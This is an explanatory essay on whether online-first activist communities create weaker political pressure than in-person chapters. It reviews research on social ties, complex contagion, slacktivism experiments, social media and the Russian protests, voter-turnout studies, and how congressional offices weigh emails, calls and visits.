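# Do online-first communities produce weaker political pressure than in-person chapters?

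## What the question compares, and where it came from

Political groups that want to change a law need people to do things like call a lawmaker's office, attend a rally or vote a particular way. Some groups find those people mainly through email lists, forums and social media. Others rely on local branches whose members meet in person, as unions and churches did long before the web. Since about 2010, activists and social scientists have argued over which kind of group gets more out of its supporters and which does more to influence a government.

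An online-first community is a group that recruits most of its members through the internet and whose members mostly deal with each other there. An in-person chapter is a local group that meets face to face regularly and has its own organisers. Both try to create political pressure, which is anything that makes a lawmaker expect to lose something by ignoring a demand or gain something by meeting it. Researchers can't observe that expectation directly, so they use outcomes they can count or date. Legislator contact is any message, call or visit from a member of the public to a lawmaker or the lawmaker's staff. Event turnout is how many people attend an action, and voter turnout is how many vote. The two are kept separate because a group can be good at raising one and bad at raising the other. Policy change, such as a legislature dropping a bill or an agency withdrawing a rule, is what the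 groups ultimately want, and it is the hardest outcome to attribute to anyone.

The term "online activism" tends to blur three facts about a group: where it finds people, where they act, and how it makes decisions. In August 2005 the staff of MoveOn, an American progressive group with a very large email list, asked members to hold vigils for Cindy Sheehan, whose son had died in Iraq and who had camped near President Bush's ranch to demand a meeting. According to the campaigner Ben Brandzel's essay in The Nation, *What Malcolm Gladwell Missed About Online Organizing and Creating Big Change*, more than 200,000 people attended 1,627 vigils. Email was the recruitment channel (the route that first brings a person in), the action was face to face, and a central staff planned it. Eight years later, a protest against the razing of Gezi Park in Istanbul also drew its crowd online. In *Twitter and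 Tear Gas*, the sociologist Tufekci (2017) reports a survey in which 69% of the protesters in the park had first heard of the protest through social media. They too acted in person, but nobody was in charge of them. Classifying both cases simply as "online" makes it hard to explain why they went differently.

### Weak ties and strong ties

The theory behind the dispute predates the web. In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) defined the strength of a tie between two people as a combination of the time they spend together, the emotional intensity, the confidences they share and the favours they do each other. By this definition, close friends and relatives have strong ties, while acquaintances have weak ones.

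Granovetter argues that if Ann is close to both Ben and Cal, then Ben and Cal will probably meet, because Ann spends so much time with each of them, and will probably get on, because friends tend to be alike. He calls a tie a bridge if it is the only route between two sets of people. If we assume for simplicity that friends of the same person always become friends, a bridge will almost always be a weak tie, because mutual friends provide other routes around a strong one. A rumour that people pass only to close friends keeps coming back to those who have heard it, while one that travels through acquaintances reaches people outside the clique.

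The data behind this were thin. Granovetter interviewed professional and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who had found their new job through a contact, 16.7% saw that contact at least twice a week, 55.6% more than once a year but less than twice a week, and 27.8% once a year or less. A colleague objected that most of anyone's ties are weak, so most job tips should come through weak ties by chance alone. Granovetter accepted that he lacked the figures to rule this out. In *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, the network scientist Watts suspects that many people who cite the paper never read it closely and might be surprised that its argument is almost entirely qualitative, with no formulas and few statistics.

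Granovetter also applied the idea to politics. The Italian community of Boston's West End could not form an organisation against the urban renewal plan that destroyed it, while Charlestown, another working-class district, defeated the city's plan there. West Enders saw the same relatives and friends several times a week, but hardly any belonged to a formal organisation and few worked in the area. Charlestown had a rich organisational life, and most of its men worked locally. Granovetter speculated that acquaintances linked Charlestown's cliques but not the West End's. On this reading, useful weak ties come from clubs and workplaces, and a chapter of forty people contains many weak ties. It is therefore a mistake to equate "weak tie" with "online" and "strong tie" with "chapter".

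The best evidence for the importance of strong ties comes from a much more dangerous setting. Freedom Summer was a 1964 project that took volunteers, most of them white students from northern universities, to Mississippi to register Black voters. Klansmen murdered three civil rights workers there in June. In a 1986 study, the sociologist Doug McAdam compared the application forms of 720 people who went with those of 241 who applied but did not go. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work already, and had stronger and more extensive ties to other participants. The comparison is a good one because everyone in it had volunteered. Belief in the cause could lead someone to apply, as McAdam's model proposes, but friends, organisations and past activism seem to have determined who went.

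The study does not show that "strong ties make activists", though later writers often reduce it to that. Ties to other participants were one of three differences. People with several friends on the project may also have cared more in ways that a form does not record. And they were deciding whether to risk a beating or worse for a summer, which is very different from deciding whether to call a senator's office.

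### Gladwell's argument and the replies

In October 2010 the journalist Malcolm Gladwell used this research to attack the idea that Twitter and Facebook were remaking protest. "Small Change: Why the Revolution Will Not Be Tweeted", in the New Yorker, set off most of the later argument. Its reasoning, as The Nation and Common Dreams' *Is Social Networking Useless for Social Change?* (2010) restate it, comes down to five premises:

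1. Challenging an entrenched power takes high-risk activism.
2. People take such risks when they have strong ties to others who are taking them.
3. Social media platforms run on weak ties: people follow strangers on Twitter and keep up with acquaintances on Facebook.
4. A sustained campaign, such as the Montgomery bus boycott, needs discipline and a central hierarchy.
5. Social media build networks, which decide by consensus and have no chain of command.

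Gladwell concluded that online tools help activists to speak out but make it "harder for that expression to have any impact". His main example was the lunch-counter sit-in at Greensboro, North Carolina, in February 1960. The Wilson Quarterly (2011) recounts that the four students who began it were two pairs of roommates from one dormitory, and that three had been at high school together. Gladwell acknowledged that weak ties bring people new ideas and information.

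Clay Shirky, a professor of new media at New York University, answered a few months later. *The Political Power of Social Media* (Shirky, 2011) calls the complaint about people who join a Facebook group and do nothing else "correct but not central". Critics call this clicktivism or slacktivism, meaning online support that requires almost nothing of the supporter. Shirky argued that committed people can still use the same tools well, even if uncommitted people cannot click their way to a better world. The tools make coordination easier and produce what soldiers call shared awareness, in which each person knows the situation and knows that everyone else knows it too. In January 2001, when loyalists in the Philippine Congress voted to set aside evidence against President Estrada, forwarded text messages helped bring over a million people onto a Manila road within days, and Congress reversed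 itself. In South Korea in 2008, teenage fans of a boy band took to the streets to protest against American beef after discussing it on a board with around 800,000 active members.

Shirky listed failures in Belarus, Iran and Thailand alongside the successes, and complained that the debate kept shrinking to "dueling anecdotes". He also thought that successful protests come at the end of a long process and do not replace it, which is closer to Gladwell's view than the tone of their exchange suggests. He wrote mostly about the fall of governments, so his examples are weak evidence about whether a group can influence a committee vote on a technology bill.

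Brandzel disputed each premise. He answered the claim that social media run on weak ties with the example of a walkout by New Jersey students over education cuts on 27 April 2010. An 18-year-old had posted a Facebook event and invited her friends. Sign-ups passed 16,000, and thousands of students left their classrooms, some of them under threat of suspension. Brandzel wrote that many took the risk after seeing close friends sign up on Facebook, so the platform was connecting people who had strong ties. He answered the Greensboro story by citing the sociologists Kenneth Andrews and Michael Biggs, who found "a surprising lack of evidence" that social networks carried the sit-ins from city to city. Students elsewhere mostly learned of them from news reports. Friendship may therefore explain why the first four students acted, and newspapers why the sit-ins spread. He answered the claim about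 hierarchy with the example of MoveOn, whose staff put a plan for six million calls to voters in the 2006 elections to a binding vote of members. The members went on to make more than seven million.

MoveOn is enough to refute the claim that groups which recruit online cannot have a command structure, but the calls are much weaker evidence of an effect on voter turnout. Brandzel notes that they reached more voters than the margin of victory in 32 states and districts, but a call does not guarantee a vote, and some of those voters would have gone to the polls anyway. He also acknowledged that the walkout had not reversed the cuts, and that it stayed an isolated event because the New Jersey students, unlike the Greensboro students, had no national organisation to take it further.

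For lawmaking in a democracy, the weakest premise is probably the one about risk, which neither reply challenges much. Signing up to speak at a hearing is tedious, but nobody goes to jail for it. The Freedom Summer findings are less relevant to a campaign that needs ten thousand phone calls and no arrests, whatever platform it uses. This doesn't weaken the premise about hierarchy, since a phone campaign still needs somebody to decide when to call and what to ask for.

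### Why one contact may not be enough

Gladwell's critics did not explain why a friend's example should move people when an acquaintance's does not. Centola and Macy had already given a more exact account in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), which distinguished simple from complex contagions. In a simple contagion, one source is enough. A person who hears a football score once can pass it on. In a complex contagion, a person acts only after contact with at least two different people who have already acted, so ten reminders from the same friend still count as one source. Centola and Macy give four reasons why protest might be a complex contagion: a protest is more valuable and less burdensome for each person when others take part; a surprising claim is easier to believe when several people make it; joining looks more acceptable once several friends have joined; and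 excitement builds in a crowd.

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee live in one town and all know each other, and Eve, Fay, Gus and Hal live in another and all know each other. The only link between the towns is that Dee once met Eve on a forum. If Ann hears a rumour, she tells her three friends, Dee tells Eve, Eve tells the rest, and all eight know. Now suppose Ann and Ben decide to go on a risky march, and everybody else will go only if they know at least two people who are going. Cal and Dee both know Ann and Ben, so they join. Eve knows only one marcher, Dee, so she stays at home, and so does the rest of her town. If Eve also knows Cal, she marches, but Fay, Gus and Hal still stay at home because Eve is the only marcher they know. With a third link, between Dee and Fay, Fay knows two marchers and goes, and then Gus and Hal go too.

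Centola and Macy call the number of links the width of the bridge. The rumour needs a width of one and the march a width of three. Scattered contacts between distant people spread the rumour very well but may be useless for the march. This gives a mechanism by which chapters could produce stronger pressure. It also weakens the link between that mechanism and meeting face to face, because the example depends on overlapping contacts, not on affection or the forum. A chat group has that overlap when its members all know each other, and *Complex contagions* (2022) points out that wide bridges also form on sites like Facebook.

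Field evidence suggests that some behaviour spreads this way, though little of it concerns politics. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2017) reviews a trial in 200 villages in Malawi, where researchers trained a few farmers in a planting technique and watched whether others copied them. In 45% of the villages where these farmers were chosen by the usual local method, nobody had copied the technique after three years. Choosing them with a complex-contagion model made uptake in a village 56% more likely. The review also reports that people were more likely to join Facebook in its early days when several friends invited them, especially friends from separate parts of their lives.

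More recent modelling has weakened the theory somewhat. The march example assumes that nobody ever goes with only one contact, but real people are less rigid. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) gave each person a base chance of acting after contact with a few adopters and a higher chance once the number of different adopters reached a threshold. Suppose Eve has a 20% chance of marching on Dee's word alone. If Dee has one such acquaintance in each of ten towns, the chance that at least one of them marches is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Scattered ties reach more people but put less pressure on each than clustered ties do, so which kind spreads action better depends on the size of each effect. In the simulations, clustered networks beat random ones by a 5% margin in at most 22% of the combinations tried. The advantage shrinks further when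 people stay influential for longer after acting or have more contacts. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) reached a similar result with data on households in rural China. Adding 10% more long, random ties sped up spread more than adding 25% more ties between people who already had a friend in common.

That 22% is a share of the model's possible settings, not of real behaviour. Clusters do best when hardly anyone acts after a single contact and nearly everyone acts after several. That may well be true of risky protest, such as getting arrested, but it probably isn't true of emailing a representative. If so, an online-first community should have little trouble spreading a request to send an email and much more trouble spreading a request to risk arrest, unless its members' contacts overlap.

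### What a group can do after its first action

The discussion so far concerns how people come to act once. In *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012), the political scientists W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg asked who holds a protest together. In ordinary collective action, an organisation supplies a common identity, recruits members and tells them what to do. In what they called connective action, people share a loose theme that each can make personal ("We are the 99 percent" is the usual example), and the social media network does much of what an organisation's staff would have done. They also described a middle form, in which established organisations stay in the background and supply tools. People find it satisfying in itself to post their own version of the theme, so the expectation that others will act anyway is less of a reason not to take part.

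Tufekci worries about what those groups skip. The 1963 March on Washington took six months to prepare. Dozens of organisations worked on it with index cards and mimeograph machines, and the planners even kept mayonnaise out of the packed lunches in case it spoiled in the August heat. People who spend months settling arguments about buses learn how to settle later arguments and whom to trust with them. Tufekci calls these gains network internalities. Organisers can now fill a square using a hashtag, without any of that preparation. She compares the internet to the Sherpas who carry oxygen and fix ropes for inexperienced climbers on Everest, because it helps movements grow very quickly, but they discover what they lack when they run into trouble.

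The situation at Gezi Park changed when the government offered to put the park's future to a vote. The protesters had no leaders, so the government had chosen the people it would negotiate with. Those in the park split into groups, some with hundreds of people, and talked for about nine hours, but they had no way to make a binding decision. Some began taking down tents while others stayed, and within hours the police cleared the park. The park survived, at least for a time, but the ruling party comfortably won two major elections in the following year. Tufekci calls this inability to change course after a spectacular start "tactical freeze".

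So two crowds of the same size can mean different things to a politician. The 1963 march was a costly signal, an act that shows how much people care because it takes effort, time or risk. It also showed that there was an organisation behind it that could do more. A crowd that gathers in a day may have no such organisation behind it. But online action can also be a costly signal. Tufekci points out that a dissident in China can risk far more by tweeting than a marcher does in Washington. She also credits online networks with achievements, above all in getting attention. Black Lives Matter put police killings on the national agenda in the United States, which the NAACP, a long-established civil rights organisation, had not managed to do.

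Her evidence comes from interviews, observation and case comparisons, mostly of left-wing movements that distrusted leaders on principle. That principle may have caused the freeze, and the internet may only have let the movements follow it at scale. MoveOn's members also joined online, but MoveOn could change tactics because it had a staff and a way to hold a vote.

In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han distinguished mobilising, which gets many people to do one thing once, from organising, which trains people to lead others over time. This distinction is more useful than the one between online and in-person groups. Han compared chapters within national associations, some with very active memberships and some without. The most active chapters both mobilised and organised, while others had one dedicated volunteer who did nearly everything alone.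 A group that meets in person every month is therefore not necessarily organising, and an online-first community could in principle train leaders, though it would have to do so deliberately.

### Why the comparison is hard

Most groups organise both online and in person. The Wisconsin protests of February and March 2011, the largest American labour protest in a generation, began as a local reaction to a state policy. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Disruptive Hybridity* remarks that nobody thinks Twitter caused them, but that the internet was essential in connecting them to supporters. Crediting only online or only in-person organising would leave out part of what happened. It is better to ask how people first heard of each campaign, what the group then asked them to do, and what can be shown to have followed.

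Self-selection is a worse problem, because it can produce a difference between groups even when neither group affects its members. Suppose a cause has 1,000 supporters, of whom 100 will call their representative whatever group they belong to and 900 never will. A chapter opens, and 40 of the callers join it along with 10 of the others, while everyone else stays on the email list. Now 80% of chapter members call (40 of 50), against 6% of the list (60 of 950). The chapter looks more than twelve times as effective per member, though it has changed nobody's behaviour and the list still produces more calls in total. A comparison therefore has to say whether it measures calls per member or total calls, and it needs some way to separate a group's effect on people from the kind of people it attracts. Random assignment is the cleanest way, and experiments on online supporters use it. McAdam's method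 of comparing people who had all applied is the next best, but for most of the movements in this debate nobody has even that kind of comparison.

The cases people argue from are mostly ones that got big, partly because groups that fail early leave little record. Granovetter noticed this problem in 1973, writing that an unpopular innovation that stays inside a few cliques is stillborn, "never finding its way into a diffusion study". A chapter that gave up after four meetings leaves perhaps a few emails, and a dead forum is not much easier to find. Black activists held sit-ins in Durham, Wichita and Oklahoma City in 1957 and 1958. They protested alongside friends, and some had the support of organisations, but people rarely mention these sit-ins when they explain why the Greensboro sit-in spread.

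## What people do after joining or signing online

A website's records include people who signed up and then did nothing, whom histories of movements seldom mention. In the late 2000s, an application called Causes let Facebook users join a campaign page, invite friends to it and donate. One of the largest pages was Save Darfur, a campaign against mass killing in western Sudan. In *The Structure of Online Activism*, Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich (2014) analysed records from the page's first 989 days, which showed when each member joined, who had invited them and how much they gave.

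By January 2010 the page had 1,174,612 members, who had donated a total of $90,776, or less than eight cents each. Lewis and colleagues calculated rates of activity only for the 1,085,463 people who had joined at least 300 days earlier, so that recent members who had had little time to act wouldn't distort the results. Of these, 99.76% had never given money and 72.19% had never recruited anyone. The page depended on a small share of its members. Without the most influential 1%, and everyone they recruited directly or through others, it would have lost 62.84% of its membership and 46.54% of its donations.

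"The Structure of Online Activism" concluded that Facebook had "conjured an illusion of activism". The donation figures support this. Charities that ask by post usually get a donation from 2% to 8% of people, compared with 0.24% of the Facebook page's members, and the Save Darfur campaign raised over $1 million by post in the 2008 fiscal year. Recruitment looks stronger than the paper's conclusion suggests, because about 300,000 of the longer-standing members persuaded at least one other person to join. The records also cover only donations and recruitment, so a member who did neither but phoned a senator every week would appear inactive.

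The odds of donating were about 3.6 times as high for people who found the page themselves as for those who came through an invitation. Among the invited, the odds were about seven times as high if the person who invited them had also donated. This looks like the self-selection problem again, since the keenest people needed no invitation and keen people probably have keen friends. The membership count displayed on the page may also have made each member feel less needed, as Lewis and colleagues suspect, whereas in a chapter of twelve everyone notices who didn't come.

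### Whether one click replaces the next act

None of this shows that joining the page made anyone less active, because most members might have done nothing for Darfur anyway. Critics of clicktivism often make the stronger claim that the small act replaces a larger one because people feel they have already helped. To test that, researchers have to offer the small act to some people and not to others.

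*The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014) examined whether people who give token support go on to help more, using several kinds of support, not all of it online. In one study, the researchers offered people on a Canadian campus a free poppy, which Canadians wear to remember the war dead. Some wore the poppy and others received it in an envelope. Soon afterwards, someone asked them to donate to veterans, and those with the poppy in an envelope gave more. Other studies in the paper also found that people helped more after private support than after public support. The researchers suggest that a public gesture satisfies the wish to look good, while a private one reminds people of what they value.

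The paper mainly compares public with private support, so the difference in later help could arise because private support increases it, although people often cite the gap as proof that public clicks reduce later help. If the explanation is right, different online acts should have different consequences, because some, such as changing a profile picture, are public and others, such as emailing a representative, are normally private.

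Lee and Hsieh (2013), in *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?*, found no evidence that signing a petition replaces donating. After a mass shooting at a Colorado cinema in July 2012, they recruited Americans through an online job site and showed each person a real petition to the White House for or against a ban on assault rifles, to match that person's views. They invited a randomly chosen majority to sign it and gave the control group no invitation. Every participant had a one-in-ten chance of receiving a $5 bonus and could choose to donate part of it to charity. When the charity campaigned on guns, 62.9% of those who had signed chose to donate, compared with 46.5% of the control group.

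But those who signed had chosen to, and may have cared more. Lee and Hsieh adjusted for attitudes and past giving, though it is safer to compare everyone who was invited, whether or not they signed, with the control group, because the invitations were assigned at random. Of the 266 people invited, 147 (55%) donated. This cuts the lead over the control group from 16 percentage points to about 9, which could be chance in groups of this size. When donations to the gun charities and an unrelated reading charity are combined, the invitation raised the average donation from $0.98 to $1.25, which is less likely to be chance. Part of that increase came from people who refused to sign. Refusers who gave to the reading charity gave more than donors in the control group did, perhaps out of guilt.

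The participants also rated how likely they were to take other actions in future. Those who signed gave slightly higher ratings than the control group for signing another petition or writing to the government, but not for attending a protest.

Schumann and Klein (2015), in *Substitute or stepping stone?*, got the opposite result in three small experiments, with 76, 59 and 48 participants. In the first two, Belgian students read the website of an environmental group that supposedly shared their views. Some, chosen at random, then wrote a comment supporting the group for other members to see. All the students rated how willing they were to represent the group at a panel discussion about a proposed highway. On a seven-point scale, the commenters averaged 4.08 and the others 4.78 in the first experiment, and 3.56 and 4.28 in the second. Across the three experiments, a small online act also made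 participants less willing to join a demonstration and less likely to sign a petition.

Schumann and Klein found little support for the usual explanation for clicktivism, that clicking makes people feel good about themselves. In the second experiment, the commenters felt no more important or confident than the others, but they thought it less important to contribute to the group's success, apparently because they believed they had just done so. A group could respond by telling supporters what still needs doing.

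Students were randomly assigned to write a comment or not, so this is cleaner evidence than the 62.9% figure. But they had known their group for only a few minutes, and they mostly reported what they were willing to do. A real group can write to the same person again a week later, when they may no longer feel they have done their share.

A third possibility is that the effect depends on the person. In *All click, no action?*, 143 people, most of them around 20, could share an article from an invented campaign against domestic violence on their own social media. The researchers then told each of them, at random, that sharing made a large or a small difference. A week later, those who had shared reported more activism for other causes, but only if they had already been active online and had been told that sharing made a large difference. Only 36 people shared anything, so this is weak evidence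 at best. It would fit the Darfur records, where a small minority accounted for most of the activity.

None of these experiments required anyone to phone a lawmaker or go to a rally. They give little reason to think that signing a petition makes people less likely to take larger actions, or that it leads people to take them without further effort by the group.

### A social network and the Russian protests

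Actual protests provide better evidence on event turnout. In December 2011, Russians demonstrated against fraud in that month's parliamentary election. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) examined whether VK, Russia's equivalent of Facebook, had contributed. They studied 625 cities, of which 133 had a protest on the first weekend after the vote. Comparing cities with many and few VK users would prove little, since a young, educated city might have more VK users and more protesters. They needed a cause of VK's popularity in a city that was unrelated to the city's politics.

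Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 by inviting students at Saint Petersburg State University to apply, and he approved each account himself. The first users' friends and relatives at home were then more likely to join, which gave VK a head start in those cities. As a result, cities that happened to send more students to the university when Durov studied there had more VK users in 2011. The number of students who had attended several years earlier or later did not have this effect. Enikolopov and colleagues used the number from Durov's years to predict VK use, holding the earlier and later numbers constant so that a city's general links with the university could not explain the result. Economists call a chance difference used this way an instrument, and researchers have used rain on the day of Tea Party rallies in much the same way.

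By one estimate, 10% more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. About 21% of the cities had a protest on the weekend studied. In a city with that chance of a protest, 10% more users would raise it to about 26%. If 1,000 people would otherwise have marched, about 1,190 would march.

VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested in the last Soviet years, in the labour disputes of 1997 to 2002 or in 2005, before VK existed. This is evidence against the concern that VK caught on in cities that had always been rebellious. When the researchers repeated the analysis with students from more than 60 other Russian universities, Durov's cohort stood out as an unusually good predictor of VK use. They later corrected mistakes in two control variables, and the results held.

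VK seems to have worked by helping people who were already angry arrange where and when to meet, rather than by turning people against the government. Where more people used it, the pro-government vote was higher, and in a survey a few weeks before the election people there were less likely to say they would protest. Activists set up a VK group in almost every city that had a protest. VK's effect on protests was larger in big cities, where people need more coordination. Protests were smaller in cities where users were split between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud on both. Below a certain level of VK use there was no visible effect, as one would expect if people wait until enough others are going.

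This is good evidence against the idea that social media only draw people away from street protest. It is weaker evidence for online-first communities, because VK was a recruitment channel that had spread through friends and relatives, and it helped people in the same city meet. In *Social media and protest participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) add that the protests surprised the Russian government, and that a government which expects protests can censor or manipulate what people post. The study also measures turnout rather than whether protesters got what they wanted, and the disputed election result stood.

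### Who does the asking

The way a group asks people to act online can affect whether they do. Coppock, Guess and Ternovski (2016) ran two experiments with the Twitter followers of a nonprofit advocacy group that wanted signatures for an online petition. The group's public tweets had no effect, while private messages to followers were highly effective. Addressing people as "organizers" rather than "followers" made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, some people tweeted a link to the petition after getting a message, and their own followers became more likely to sign. These tweets were also public, but they came from a person the readers followed rather than an organisation.

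Han (2016), in *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism*, used three field experiments to test whether people are more likely to sign petitions, recruit others or attend meetings when they feel some relationship with whoever is asking. Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation*, written for campaigners, summarises the finding as "people are more likely to take action if a relationship exists". 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023) describes what appears to be one of the three experiments, in which researchers randomly assigned 3,750 members of an advocacy organisation to control and treatment groups and varied how personal the emails and phone calls to them were.

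A group can send personal emails and make phone calls without ever meeting its members, so these results don't necessarily favour chapters. Chapters have the advantage of built-in relationships, while an online-first community with a million members would need a great many people to write to them personally. The experiments also started with people who had already joined something, so they provide little evidence about strangers. Because signing a petition is very different from leading others, the effects on recruiting and meetings matter more to the distinction between mobilising and organising.

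### Votes per 10,000 people

Voter turnout is easier to measure than most political acts because American states keep records of who voted. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Facebook on the day of the November 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million American users saw a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Another group saw the reminder without the pictures, and a control group saw nothing (Kiderra, 2012, *Facebook Boosts Voter Turnout*). The reminder without pictures had no measurable effect on voting.

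Live Science's *Facebook Friends Carry Huge Influence on Voter Turnout* puts the total at 340,000 extra voters. The researchers attributed about 60,000 of these to people seeing the message themselves and about 280,000 to its influence on their friends. Nearly all of that influence passed between close friends, who were more likely to know each other face to face. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found increased voting among both the people who saw the message and their close friends.

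The usual comparison is with door-to-door canvassing. For *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, Gerber and Green (2000) randomly assigned about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, to receive visits, calls, letters or nothing. Visits raised turnout by about 9 percentage points among people who spoke to a canvasser, and calls made no clear difference. In *Getting Out the Vote in Local Elections*, Green, Gerber and Nickerson (2003) found that visits had an average effect of about 7 points in six other American cities.

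The Facebook reminder reached 61 million people and produced 340,000 extra votes, or 56 for every 10,000 people who saw it. Without the influence on friends, the figure is about 10. If a doorstep conversation raises turnout by 7 percentage points, 10,000 conversations produce 700 extra votes. But if canvassers speak to only three in ten people on their list, 10,000 names lead to 3,000 conversations and 210 extra votes.

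A conversation is therefore about twelve times as effective as the reminder, but canvassers would need nearly five million conversations to match Facebook's total, or about 800,000 hours of work at six an hour. Facebook could show a message to 61 million people because it owned the site. An online-first community that posts there can't do that, and the Twitter experiments suggest that many of its public posts may have no effect.

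The calculation also slightly favors Facebook, because its 56 votes include the effect on friends and the canvassers' 700 do not. Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious?*, sent canvassers to households with two voters and estimated that 60% of the effect on the person who opened the door passed to the other. These figures may overstate how well canvassing works outside the United States. Bhatti and colleagues (2019), in *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?*, pooled the European trials and found a much smaller effect there.

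### What the surveys find on average

Most studies in this field are surveys that ask people how much they use the internet and how active they are. The sociologist Boulianne has combined their results several times, including in *Social Media Use and Participation* (2015), which covers 36 studies. More than 80% of the estimates were positive, meaning that people who used social media more also took part more in civic and political life, but only half were statistically significant. Studies that followed the same people over time were less likely to find a clear positive link than one-off surveys, as one would expect if some of the link exists because politically active people like to use social media. The link with taking part in election campaigns was minimal.

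*Twenty Years of Digital Media Effects on Civic and Political Participation* (Boulianne, 2020) drew on more than 300 studies from 50 countries and found that the relationship between digital media use and participation grew stronger over time, as the internet gave people more ways to express political views as well as read about them. *A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence on Digital Media and Democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 496 articles and found benefits such as higher participation, especially in emerging democracies, but also harms such as lower political trust. The average relationship with participation in this literature is positive and usually modest, and the causal effect is probably smaller than the correlation.

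Before the 2020 American election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and had a random subset deactivate their accounts for six weeks. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024) reports that political participation fell among those who left, mainly because they did less online. The effect on voter turnout was close to zero. This does not contradict the 2010 reminder, since an effect of half a percentage point would be hard to detect in a sample of that size. People who left Facebook also kept their friends, their email and any local group they belonged to, so the experiment measures the effect of losing one site rather than a whole community.

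## How lawmakers weigh emails, calls and visits

When someone writes to a member of Congress, an intern or a junior aide usually handles the message first. According to *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*, a guide for campaigners, staff check that the sender lives in the member's district and separate requests for help, such as a veteran asking about benefits, from opinions on policy. They log each opinion in a database, group it with similar ones and send a reply, often one already on file. Most offices then summarise what people have written about in a "mail report", typically once a week. Only half of them give the report to the member, while 78% give it to the chief of staff.

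House members can each employ at most 18 full-time staff, and the average House office received an estimated 65,000 emails in 2020, or 1,250 a week. Staff estimate that at least two-thirds of incoming messages are form emails, which an advocacy group writes and a supporter signs.

Whether an office logs a message depends on how it arrives. For *Managing constituent correspondence*, Abernathy surveyed and interviewed staff in 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014. In 95% of them, staff logged every letter and email, largely because software did it for them. They had to enter other contacts by hand, so only 79% of offices logged phone calls, 9% logged Facebook messages and 6% logged Twitter messages. These practices may have changed since then.

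Many offices also did not record what people wanted. Staff in 89% of the offices tagged each message with an issue, but only 65% noted which side the writer was on. If 300 people write in favour of a bill and 100 against, an office that tags only the issue records 400 contacts and has no record that supporters outnumber opponents three to one. Only nine of the offices told Abernathy that their mail reports gave a count for and against.

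Because staff look for constituents, a national campaign seems much smaller to each office than to its organisers. A petition with 50,000 signatures spread evenly across the country has about 115 from each of the 435 House districts.

Offices often don't know their districts well enough to make up for poor records. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) asked senior congressional staff to estimate constituents' support for various policies, then compared the estimates with actual opinion. Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion* reports that the survey covered chiefs of staff and legislative directors in 91 offices and asked about five proposals, including the repeal of Obamacare. The estimates were badly wrong, and they were more skewed among staff who relied heavily on business and conservative groups for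 information. A lawmaker's idea of the district can therefore depend on who has been in touch, so any group that can get its members to make contact may be able to influence it.

Staff disagree about whether that contact matters. Those quoted in LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress* said constituents' opinions had little value for policy, and described their replies mainly as a way to keep people happy. But The Monkey Cage's *How Constituent Contact Matters in the U.S. Congress* (2013) describes interviews with more than 80 House members and senior staff, which found that letters, emails and calls influenced how lawmakers saw their districts and, in turn, how they behaved. Both accounts could be true if no single email changes a vote but an office comes to picture its constituents as the people who write.

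In testimony to Congress, Neblo (2025) reported that college graduates were more likely to contact officials, so the people lawmakers hear from are not a random sample. He also reported that most people who contact Congress use low-effort digital channels such as email and online petition forms. Many more people could be persuaded to make contact. The 2025 survey behind that testimony found that more than seven in ten American adults were willing to engage directly with elected officials on important issues (Institute for Democratic Engagement and Accountability, 2025).

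### Why a visit might count for more

The theory of costly signalling explains why the same words might have more influence in person. A lawmaker can't see how much a stranger cares about a bill, but can judge it from the effort the stranger made, if people who care more are more willing to make that effort.

Suppose 2,000 constituents mildly favour a bill and another 50 care enough to decide their vote on it. An email takes two minutes, so 200 of the mild supporters and 40 of the keen ones send one. Only one email in six comes from someone whose vote is at stake. A visit takes most of an afternoon, so only two mild supporters and ten keen ones come, and five visitors in six have a vote at stake. A visit is therefore much better evidence than an email that the lawmaker could lose a vote, although four times as many keen supporters emailed as visited.

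The effort people make to contact a lawmaker is a misleading measure of how much they care when the same contact is harder for some than for others. A retired lawyer can visit an office on a Tuesday morning more easily than a nurse who has just worked a night shift. A lawmaker who counts only visitors will give too much weight to people with free time, a car and the confidence to deal with officials.

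Chen, Lee and Marble (2018) tested the theory in a national survey of local policymakers in the United States, reported in *How Policymakers Evaluate Online versus Offline Constituent Messages*. In a conjoint experiment, the officials judged invented cases whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. The officials rated social media messages as much less informative and less influential than identical messages delivered in person. The researchers estimated that a message received online from 47 constituents had as much influence as the same message from one constituent in person.

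Suppose an online-first community persuades 940 residents of a town to message a councillor, while an in-person chapter persuades 20 to visit. At 47 messages to one visit, the two efforts would have equal influence. They might also take about the same amount of work. If a message takes two minutes and a visit takes an hour and a half with travel, each group's supporters would spend roughly 30 hours in total. On those assumptions, the officials weigh messages and visits roughly in proportion to the effort each takes, as the theory would predict.

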